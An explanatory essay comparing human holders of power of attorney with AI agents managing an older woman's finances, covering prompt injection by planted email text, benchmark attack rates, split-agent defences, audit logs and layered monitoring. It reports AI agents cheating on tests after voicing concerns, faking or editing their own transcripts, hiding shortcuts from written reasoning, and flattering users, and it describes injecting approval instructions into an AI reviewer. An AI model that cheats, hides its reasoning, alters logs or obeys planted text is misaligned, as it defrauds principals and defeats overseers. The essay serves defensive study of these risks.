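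The woman loses the same money whether her agent misreads insurance policies or its provider takes commissions from the insurer, but the remedy differs. A more capable model may solve the first problem, but in the second case it may only become better at choosing policies that pay a commission.

One clue is whether the agent recognized the rule it broke. The UK's AISI, which did not prompt any model to cheat, defines cheating as going outside a test's permitted scope or doing something the rules expressly forbid. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, which is hard to describe as a misunderstanding. By contrast, the agent that thought it had deleted the names seems to have made an honest mistake.

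Users' reports suggest that much misbehavior comes from agents doing too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports, which nobody has verified. An AI model sorted them into overlapping categories. About 43% involved overeagerness and 6% cheating, though a catch-all category also held about 43%. Cheating is probably more common than these figures suggest, because users notice a deleted folder much more easily than a quote the agent never obtained.

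If a provider steers its agent toward sellers it has deals with, the agent's mistakes may show a pattern. A merely careless agent should overpay sellers with and without a deal at similar rates. Suppose half of the suitable sellers have a deal, and a reviewer finds 20 purchases where the agent missed a cheaper equivalent. If the agent was only careless, about ten of those purchases should have gone to sellers with a deal. If 16 or more did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because that would happen only about 0.6% of the time if the mistakes were independent. There could still be an innocent reason, such as those sellers having websites that are easier for software to read. The reviewer would also need to know what else was for sale on the day of each purchase, which a bank statement does not show.

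## How third parties can turn an AI agent against its principal

A dishonest relative can get the principal to sign a real power of attorney instead of forging one. He might threaten her, which the law calls duress, or use undue influence, meaning pressure, often from someone she depends on, that replaces her wishes with his. Several of the experts Keilitz and colleagues interviewed believed that duress and undue influence were more common than fraudulent documents. Their belief is an impression rather than a count, but it is plausible because signing a power of attorney takes so little.

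The experts wanted lawyers who draft these documents to assess the client's capacity and interview her alone, without the proposed agent. They also wanted judges to learn about "new best friend" and "sweetheart" schemes, in which someone befriends or courts an older person to get at their money.

These schemes target the principal. An AI agent gives a swindler a second target, because anyone who can steer the 82-year-old woman's agent can use its access to her accounts without speaking to her. Swindlers can also still target her directly. For example, a caregiver could sit beside her and have her tell the agent to pay him. The instruction would come from the right person through the right account, and the agent would have no equivalent of the private interview to find out whose idea the payment was.

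### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

Prompt injection, or planted text that an agent takes as an instruction, can arrive in an ordinary email. In an example from Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5.1, an email contains hidden text telling the reader to forward a month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks her agent to summarize her inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if she had asked it to. The attacker needs no password and does not have to know who she is.

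A well-written conventional program keeps commands and data apart. If a customer types "send me $500" in the reference field of a bank transfer, the bank's software only stores the words. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text, including the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the email it is reading. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes all of it in the same way, and any part can affect what it does next. Developers train models to obey the user and not the email, and they usually do, but some wordings can still get a model to follow the email's instructions.

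The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads. To pay an electricity bill, it has to follow the bill's instructions on how much to pay, by what date and into which account. Suppose it then receives a message that the electricity company has changed banks. The agent should use the new account if the message is genuine, but doing so would give the principal's money away if the message is fraudulent. A genuine message and a fraudulent one could be worded identically, so the agent would have to check with the company through some other channel.

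### Persuasion without hidden instructions

The false bank details would also deceive many people, since they rely on an ordinary lie. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested AI agents against both ordinary lies and prompt injection. They built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The customers and businesses were invented. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and her agent had to find a suitable business, ask it questions and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

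**benefit to the customer = value of the purchase − price**

where the value was twice the usual price of the items if the purchase met every requirement, and zero otherwise. If a meal usually cost $20, an agent that found the right one for $18 gained its customer $22. An agent that paid $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she had asked for lost her the whole $18.

In the manipulation tests, a business could add fake awards, invented reviews, frightening claims about its competitors or injected instructions to its description. The injected instructions were either plain or disguised as an emergency warning. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the false emergency had some effect on Gemini. Injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.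 The two small models also sent it more payments when it used fake awards and reviews.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably resist the same tricks better. But the largest effect that Bansal and colleagues found involved no deception. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to deceive, took the first offer every time under some conditions. A seller who knew this could win the woman's business by sending her agent a poor but honest offer within a second.

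When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early and accepted them. If so, a seller might gain by filling the search results with near-identical listings, though the experiment did not test that. A filter for hostile text would not help against a fast offer or a crowded results page, because neither contains such text.

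### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%), including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked against several families of models and for 21 of the 41 behaviors tested. According to the paper, this suggests that the weakness lies in how models generally follow instructions rather than in one company's product.

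Gray Swan, which organizes such competitions, turns the attacks into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacker tries to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment the user did not intend. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test.

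*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found higher rates than Gray Swan did. It counted 19.6% of attacks as having compromised the agent, or 15.4% under a stricter automatic check. The rates may be higher partly because *INFUSE* included older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini. That model completed 77.5% of its tasks when not under attack and 62.6% when attacked, so an attack may also leave the user's task undone.

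The rates depend on the attacks and the agent's task as well as on the model. The Decoder reported that 15 attempts broke Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure was 4.8% on the September version, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it was operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

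### What a low rate per attempt can hide

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

**1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

Real attempts are not fully independent, because an agent that withstands one attack in a given situation will often withstand similar ones. The Decoder reports that against Claude Opus 4.5, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. Independent attempts would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk from a long campaign, but that risk is still far higher than the 4.7% for a single attack.

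Anthropic reports both kinds of figure for tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. The table shows results with Anthropic's "probes" switched on. These automated checks inspect what the agent reads before the model acts on it. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. The web browsing test used a fixed set of attacks, with ten attempts each, and added a second check on the agent's actions.

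| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

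In the first row, fewer than one attempt in 250 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in more than a quarter of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 22 scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker ones. This offers little reassurance to a principal who doesn't know whether her own arrangement is one of the weaker ones.

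Anthropic says it deliberately made these coding tests favor the attacker, who practiced on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each failed attempt adds to the risk of detection. That risk offers less protection when the principal doesn't supervise the agent. Anyone can write to the woman's email address, and she wouldn't notice a failed attack because she doesn't read the messages.

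Browsing the web is closer to what her agent does all day, and there the result is encouraging: no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of the attacks she might face, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of such scenarios (at 95% confidence). The sample was probably not fair, because Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

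Her risk also depends on how many attacks reach her agent. If it reads four hostile messages a year and each has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 2%. Laboratory tests can estimate the 0.5%, but not whether her agent will read four hostile messages a year or 200.

### Defenses and what they cost

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers therefore combine several partial defenses. One is to help the agent distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Anthropic's probes check the agent's input for injected instructions, and a separate check can block dangerous actions before the agent takes them, so an attack has to get past both. With both, the success rate against Fable 5.1 in the browsing test fell from 2.64% to zero. Probes alone were less effective against the stronger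 version of Shade, cutting its success rate against Opus 5 from about 91% to 18%.

A safeguard against one danger can also weaken an agent's protection against another. Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes suspected dangerous cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to manipulate. In the coding test with the original Shade, the filter passed on so many requests that Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the answers. Without probes, 9.77% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

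A stricter design splits the agent in two. One part reads the electricity bill but can only fill in a form with an amount, a date and an account number. The other part can pay but never sees the bill, so hidden instructions in the bill cannot directly reach the part that controls the money. This design is less flexible, since the form has no space for a refund offer or a notice that the supplier is closing. A false account number would still fit on the form, so the paying part would need to check it against one that somebody had already verified.

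Narrow permissions reduce what an attacker can gain. Anthropic points out that any agent that can both read private data and take action is exposed to prompt injection. An agent that can read the woman's email but cannot send messages or pay bills could still give her a misleading summary, but it couldn't send her money anywhere. It would also be much less useful to her, because she got the agent so she wouldn't have to pay the bills herself. Limits on amounts and payees are a compromise that would stop a payment to a stranger but not a bad deal with an approved company.

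The agent can also ask someone to confirm an unusual action. Bansal and colleagues think their results support keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions. That is sensible advice for a customer who can compare two offers.

### Why the principal's confirmation is not enough

Suppose the woman's agent believes the fraudulent message about the electricity company's new bank account and asks her to confirm the change. She says yes because the request is polite and she remembers that she has an electricity company. Her son would probably approve it without reading it. Their neighbor, who reads everything, would see a plausible account number and have no way to tell whether it belonged to the company. The request does not look dangerous, and most paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests approved even a plainly dangerous command.

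The attacker may also influence the question. If the agent believes the false message, it will probably describe the change as routine. An injected instruction could even make the agent leave out the detail that would have worried her.

Confirmation by someone else works better if that person does not depend on the agent for information. This is also why a lawyer should interview a principal without the proposed agent in the room. If the son reads only the agent's summary, the attacker needs to deceive only the agent. The son could instead phone the electricity company on the number printed on an old bill. But phoning takes time, and if the agent asks him about every payment, he will soon approve them as carelessly as he approves his own. It makes more sense for the agent to ask him only about rare changes that could be expensive, such as a new payee or new bank details.

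A second person, such as the woman's son, also offers some protection against the caregiver who tells her what to say. Asking her to confirm the instruction would not help, because the caregiver could just as easily tell her to confirm it. Her son might ask why she had started paying the caregiver twice a week, and he could ask her when the caregiver was out of the house.

### Whether human agents are harder to deceive

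Human agents seem clearly safer than AI agents from prompt injection, in the narrow sense that they don't mistake a third party's text for their principal's instructions. A daughter who opens her mother's mail may be wrong about who sent a letter, but she won't mistake a sentence in it for an order from her mother. Swindlers therefore have to win her trust or frighten her, which usually takes time and may give her a chance to ask someone else.

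Human agents also have the advantage that nobody can practice on a copy of them. Gray Swan trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against newer ones, where some of its attacks still worked. A swindler who telephones the daughter has one chance to make a first impression, but a criminal with access to the same model as the woman's agent could test a message hundreds of times before sending it, and could then send it to many other people's agents too.

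It is much less clear that people resist ordinary lies better than AI agents do. Most of the newer reports of elder financial exploitation to FinCEN concerned scams by strangers. The victims were older people who lost their own money, and a middle-aged daughter acting as agent may be more alert. But many principals appoint a husband or wife, who may be just as old. In the simulated market, the best model almost completely ignored fake awards and invented reviews. Bansal and colleagues did not test human shoppers the same way, so their results cannot show whether people would have resisted equally well.

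There is little direct evidence about human agents who were scammed. The bank reports classify cases by suspect, so if a swindler tricks a daughter into sending him her mother's savings, the case would probably look like any other scam by a stranger. The study of Court of Protection judgments looked for signs of misbehavior by agents, which an honest agent who fell for a scam might not show. The low rates of misuse that lawyers report are therefore almost no evidence of how often human agents are deceived.

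To provide the missing comparison, researchers could give AI agents and people who hold powers of attorney the same simulated inbox, with a month of bills, special offers and a few fraudulent requests, and count how many fraudulent requests each group paid. They would need to let the attackers revise their messages after each failure. Otherwise the test would measure only the first attempt, and AI agents would look safer than they are against an attacker who keeps trying.

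## What complete records add and how to review them

Someone who suspects that an agent has been deceived, careless or disloyal needs to know what it did with the money. Human agents often cannot show this. In the English court cases, the most common warning sign was a failure to keep or provide accounts. An AI agent can store a log of what it read, wrote and did, but even a complete log only partly makes up for a principal who never looked. The log makes it much easier to trace the money, but somebody still has to read it, and it is harder to tell from the log whether the principal would have wanted the money to go there.

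### What human agents must record

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires an agent by default to keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions made for the principal, but a power of attorney can waive this duty. Michigan's lawmakers removed that option when they adopted the act. The Michigan Legislature's *Agent's duties; liability; breach of fiduciary duty* (2023) requires agents to keep reasonable records whatever the power of attorney says.

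An agent who keeps records does not usually have to show them to anyone. Section 114(h) of the act, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Agent's duties*, requires an accounting only if a court orders it or someone on a short list, such as the principal or her guardian, requests it. An accounting is a statement of what the agent received, spent and holds for the principal, with supporting documents. The agent has 30 days to provide it, and gets another 30 by explaining in writing within that time why it will take longer. In West Virginia, if the agent refuses, a court can also award legal costs to the person who asked. Deadlines differ in other states. When Whitton wrote in 2007, Illinois allowed 21 days and Indiana 60.

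Several of the experts whom Keilitz and colleagues interviewed were concerned that courts had no standard form for these accountings. One Colorado court had reportedly drafted an order that asked the agent for:

- the date the power of attorney took effect
- a report of every transaction
- a list of assets and debts, including how the title to any property is held
- copies of supporting documents, such as bank statements
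- a statement of all gifts to the agent or the agent's family

One suggestion was that courts should at least check that the figures add up and fit the principal's circumstances, and that the documents are attached. A court could ignore rounding errors but would look more closely at any discrepancy above a threshold such as $1,000.

The experts also thought missing documents were often a sign of self-dealing. An agent who withdraws cash every week and keeps no receipts may have spent the money on the principal, but an agent who is stealing has a good reason not to keep receipts.

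A court does not always have to decide whether an agent misused money or only kept poor records. *Importance of Recordkeeping for Agents under a Power of Attorney*, an article by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, describes a Michigan case in which a daughter paid her mother's caregivers and laborers in cash without writing receipts. The court ordered an accounting, and after several attempts she still could not document many of the transactions, so the court rejected tens of thousands of dollars in expenses. She appealed, citing a clause in the power of attorney that excused good-faith errors of judgment. The appeals court found no sign of good faith in her records and said that she, not her mother, had to bear the loss. A rule like this gives agents a reason to keep receipts even if they expect nobody to ask for them.

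An accounting can hide a theft if nobody knows what the principal owned at the start, which is why Whitton objects to relying on accountings without a full inventory. Suppose a mother has $50,000 in a checking account and a $30,000 certificate of deposit. Her son cashes the certificate, keeps the money and leaves it out of his accounting. The accounting still balances, because he reports that the checking account fell from $50,000 to $38,000 and attaches receipts for $12,000.

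North Carolina requires an inventory and annual accounts once the principal is incapacitated, unless she has waived them. But the agent prepares the inventory, and Whitton notes that little prevents a dishonest agent from leaving things out. A full inventory also costs money to prepare and reveals the principal's finances to a court.

### What an AI agent's log adds

When the 82-year-old woman's AI agent renews her insurance, its log might contain her original instruction, the insurer's letter, any other quotes the agent opened, the reasoning it wrote down, the payment and the insurer's confirmation, each with a timestamp. The agent does not have to reconstruct any of this from memory within 30 days of a request, and it has no cash to spend without a receipt.

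The most valuable part of a complete log is probably the record of other offers the agent saw. A bank statement shows that the agent paid $450 for an item, which it had authority to do, but a log could show that it had seen the same item for $425.

Whitton's objection about the inventory is weaker for an AI agent. The agent can move money only in accounts that someone has connected to it, and the banks have records of how much was in those accounts when they were connected. The son's trick with the certificate would not work if the bank's own records showed that the certificate was cashed through the agent.

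But a reviewer also needs a starting record of what the woman wanted, since the reviewer can't tell from her request for "good insurance" that she had always bought the cheapest policy. Whoever sets up the agent should therefore write down her usual choices and account balances on the first day, while she can still confirm them.

The test for a $1,000 discrepancy between reported spending and receipts is of little use with an AI agent. It can catch a daughter who reports $12,000 of spending and has receipts for $9,000. But if an AI agent overpaid a favored seller by 6% on every purchase, each payment would match its receipt and the discrepancy would be zero.

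### Whether the log is complete

The provider will usually hold the log, since the agent runs on its servers, and the woman may see only a list of completed tasks. If a reviewer asks whether the provider steered her toward a seller, the provider controls the evidence. A daughter who keeps her own receipts has similar control, but her mother's bank has a separate record of what left the account. A reviewer can also check an AI agent's log against bank records. Any payment on the bank statement but not in the log needs an explanation.

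How long the provider keeps the log also matters. The woman's insurance renews once a year, so if the provider deletes logs after 90 days, the record of the previous choice will have been gone for nine months by the time anyone wonders why the price has gone up. The Michigan court held the daughter's missing records against her. Under the same approach, gaps in an AI agent's log would count against the provider, because the principal has no control over them.

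An agent may also be able to change its own log. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete these transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakery. All of it was small in scale, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

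Those agents were taking part in a hacking exercise, so an agent that buys groceries is much less likely to try this. Still, the incident is a good reason to store the log where the agent can add entries but cannot change old ones. Bank records also help, because the agent cannot alter them.

Even an unaltered log leaves out whatever the agent never received. It cannot show that a caregiver told the woman what to type. If her provider has a deal with an insurer, the contract is in the provider's files, not the log. If a search company left out a cheaper policy, the log will show only that the agent chose the cheapest of the three it saw. If a shop reports delivering groceries, the log will list them as delivered, whether or not they reached her kitchen.

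### Why a log shows actions better than reasons

A human agent's explanation is not always reliable, as the English case of the £75,000 gift showed. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log can store it. This text often helps the model reach a decision, but it can be unreliable too, because it may leave out something that influenced that decision.

Training can make these omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (cheating on a task) to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model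 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A reviewer who only counted mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the model was taking more of them. The penalty seems to have caused the drop in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. But the same thing could happen whenever a developer trains an agent to write reasoning that looks good to a reviewer.

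As models improve, they may also leave out more of their reasoning because they no longer need to write it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

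This matters most when the action looks normal. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A reviewer can see that an agent deleted a folder, but if the agent buys an overpriced policy from an insurer that the agent's provider favors, the payment looks ordinary and the agent may mention only the insurer's good reviews in its reasoning.

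Written reasoning is still worth reading. According to OpenAI's report on the July incident, which Henry quotes, the company's system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if it had been running. A written plan to break a rule is strong evidence of disloyalty, but the absence of anything suspicious is only weak evidence of loyalty.

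With a log, a reviewer can also investigate an AI agent's reasons by experiment. The reviewer could give the agent the same insurance offers again with the insurers' names swapped, which wouldn't work on a daughter with power of attorney because she would remember the first time. If the agent now picks the more expensive policy, which carries the favored name, the name was probably driving the choice. The reviewer should repeat the test several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

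The experiment needs the same version of the model, and providers replace their models often. In the July incident, METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a provider's agents make 1,000,000 transactions in a year, and 1,000 of them are disloyal. An automated reviewer catches 90% of the disloyal transactions but also wrongly flags 1% of the others:

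**real alarms = 1,000 × 90% = 900**

**false alarms = 999,000 × 1% = 9,990**

That makes 10,890 alarms, of which 900, or about 8%, are real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take a person 1,815 hours, roughly a year's work. The reviewer is accurate by most standards, but loyal transactions outnumber disloyal ones 999 to one, so a small error rate among the loyal ones produces most of the alarms.

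The automated reviewer would still save people a lot of work. Spending ten minutes on every transaction would take them over 166,000 hours. With the reviewer, they would spend about two hours for each disloyal transaction they find.

The table shows what would happen if the provider improved the reviewer in different ways. In the last row, a second reviewer with the same error rates checks every alarm from the first, and people see only the alarms that both raise.

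| Automated review | Disloyal transactions caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Hours of human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 1,815 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 1,830 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 317 |
| Two reviewers in turn, each catching 90% and wrongly flagging 1% | 810 | 100 | 89% | 152 |

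Reducing false alarms cuts the workload by more than four-fifths, while catching more of the disloyal transactions barely changes it. Fewer false alarms probably also make people check more carefully. Anthropic's testers missed more dangerous commands after they had answered many harmless requests, and someone whose last 20 alarms were all false may not look closely at the next one.

The second reviewer reduces the work further, but the two together miss 190 disloyal transactions, up from 100 with one. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both misread the same kind of insurance policy, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

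For one household the burden is small. If the woman's agent makes 600 payments a year and the rates in the first row apply, her son would get six or seven alarms a year and spend about an hour in total reviewing them. Only about one alarm every two years would be real. Even though he never opens his own statements, he could probably manage that if he knows what his mother would have wanted.

### How to find out what a reviewer misses

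The provider in the example would know that people had confirmed 900 alarms. It would not know that its reviewer catches 90% of disloyal transactions, because the other 100 disloyal transactions are among the 989,110 that the reviewer passed.

One trial judge told Keilitz and colleagues that courts should have the money to audit accountings at random, as tax authorities do with tax returns. Random audits may encourage human agents to keep better records because any agent could be audited next. They are less useful for measuring how many rare cases a reviewer misses. If the provider audited a random 300 of the transactions its reviewer had passed, the chance of finding even one of the 100 missed cases would be about 3%.

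Planted cases give a better estimate. The provider could add 100 invented disloyal transactions to a copy of the log and count how many the reviewer flags. If the reviewer's true catch rate is 90%, it should flag about 84 to 96 of them. But this measures only how well the reviewer catches the kinds of disloyalty somebody thought to invent. Random audits can turn up other kinds, so a provider should do both.

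### Using AI to review AI

A capable AI reviewer could examine each alarm in seconds. It could compare the quotes in the log, read the terms of each policy and check whether the electricity company had changed banks. AI companies already use such reviewers on their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with five stages: probes (automated checks on the model's internal activity), an AI reviewer, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a response by people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

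Layers like these can reduce the workload as the last row of the table suggests, as long as they don't share blind spots. That may be difficult to arrange. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may accept the same bad argument. If training taught the model to favor certain sellers, the monitor may not flag the purchase.

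monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every place where agents run, that they would detect a rogue agent and that the monitors can themselves be trusted. The same questions apply to a household agent. A provider may have an excellent monitor for its engineers' agents and none that checks whether an old woman paid too much for insurance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees AI agents on its own systems, but such figures would reveal little about agents that work for customers.

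Another approach is to inspect the activity inside the model as well as what it writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to translate lists of numbers from inside an AI model into ordinary text, and a second to turn that text back into numbers. The closer these numbers are to the originals, the more information the text must have preserved. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6, the team found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A similar tool might one day reveal that an agent had noticed its provider's connection to a seller but left it out of its written reasoning.

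But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward explanations that are true or easy to understand, so a plausible description could be wrong. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this kind of research, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

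These methods require access to the model's internal activity. An ordinary log does not store that activity, so the woman's son could not hire an outside expert to examine it later. Even the investigators of the July incident worked from what the agents had written, and Henry found no mention of the model's internal activity in METR's 91-page report.

An AI reviewer can also fall for the trick that fooled the agent. The log includes every email the agent read, so a hidden instruction in one of them reaches the reviewer too. An attacker who expects a reviewer could add a line telling it to approve the payment. Splitting the job between two reviewers would help, as it would for the agent. The first reviewer could look only at the amounts, the payees and the principal's written preferences.

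### What review costs the principal in privacy

Whitton explains that states usually let only a few people demand an accounting, to protect the principal's privacy and discourage relatives from meddling. She also points out that this privacy can protect an agent who is exploiting the principal. The conflict is sharper with an AI agent's log, which contains far more than an accounting does. The woman's bank statement shows that she spent $40 at a pharmacy, while the log may also contain the prescription, her doctor's email and a question she typed about whether her memory was getting worse. It also includes letters from friends who never agreed to have them reviewed.

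A reviewer has to read some private material, because the most private material sometimes explains a payment. A $2,000 transfer to a nephew looks suspicious until the reviewer reads the message in which the principal offered to help with his rent. If her son reviews the log, he may learn about the gift, and she may have had good reasons not to tell him.

She would lose less privacy if an automated reviewer read the full log and a person saw only the flagged payments, with the few messages needed to judge each one. At the rates in the example, that person would see six or seven of her 600 payments a year, most of them false alarms. The automated reviewer would be another system with access to her correspondence, though, and anyone who stole the log would have her account details.

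The provider could keep the woman's instructions, the offers the agent compared and the payment records for several years, and delete the rest of her correspondence after a few months. Those records would be enough to check whether her insurance had been a good choice. But if the agent had paid the wrong account because of a fraudulent email, the provider might delete that email before anyone noticed the missing money.

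## One agent serving many principals at once

A daughter who holds her 82-year-old mother's power of attorney usually has no other principal. If she steals or buys bad insurance, the damage is limited to one household. An AI agent doing the same job may run on a model that also handles the affairs of a million other people, so whatever leads it to choose a bad insurance policy for the mother may lead it to choose bad policies for them too.

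The million agents share their training, the provider's standing instructions and much of their payment software, so an error in any of these can affect them all. They still won't behave identically, because each one has its own principal's instructions and letters.

### When one fault reaches everyone

Suppose that a million agents fail separately, as human agents mostly do, and that each has a 1% chance of harming its principal in a given year. The expected number of principals harmed is

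**1,000,000 × 1% = 10,000**

The standard deviation is only about 100, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 the number will fall between 9,800 and 10,200.

Now suppose the agents never fail separately, but each year there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that harms every principal. The agents still harm an average of 10,000 people a year, but they harm nobody in 99 years out of 100 and a million people in the remaining year.

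| Arrangement | Average harmed per year | Most years | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million agents that fail separately | 10,000 | About 10,000 | About 10,200 |
| One model behind all the agents | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Ten unrelated models, each behind 100,000 agents | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Using ten models leaves the average unchanged but makes disasters smaller and more frequent, with one about every ten years. This works only if the models are unrelated. Some prompt injection strategies worked against several companies' models, so one attack could affect more than one of the ten.

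The pattern affects whether a provider can pay compensation. If each harmed principal loses $500, separate failures cost about $5 million a year, which a provider can budget for. The shared fault costs $500 million at once, which would take a century to save at $5 million a year.

Real agents probably fall between these extremes. For example, a fault might affect only principals who use a certain bank, while other mistakes depend on the details of one household.

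### What a quiet record is worth

If agents fail independently, a year without harm among a million principals is strong evidence of safety, because even an annual failure rate of three in a million would produce such a year only 5% of the time.

If the danger is a shared fault, the million principals together provide only one observation a year. Ten years without a disaster would have a 90% chance if the yearly risk were 1%, and a 35% chance if it were 10%. At 95% confidence, ten such years rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster.

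No provider has a record that long for household agents, and part of any record stops applying when the provider switches to a new model. A provider that advertises a million customers and no serious incidents may therefore have much less evidence of safety than people would infer from the number of customers.

Nobody knows how often human agents misuse durable powers of attorney, but the rate is unlikely to jump a hundredfold next year because it is an average over many separate people. In this one respect, human agents are better than a single AI agent serving many principals.

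All of this assumes that somebody would notice the disaster. If a shared fault moved a million principals who don't supervise their agent to worse insurance policies, that year might seem no different from the others.

### Faults that have spread or repeated

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. OpenAI said that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the update in small trials had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

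Users caught that fault quickly because they saw the flattery on their screens. An update that made a household agent slightly too willing to accept an insurer's first offer could go unnoticed for much longer.

A faulty update can also do damage that withdrawing it does not repair. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. This was ordinary security software, but AI agents also receive updates from a central source.

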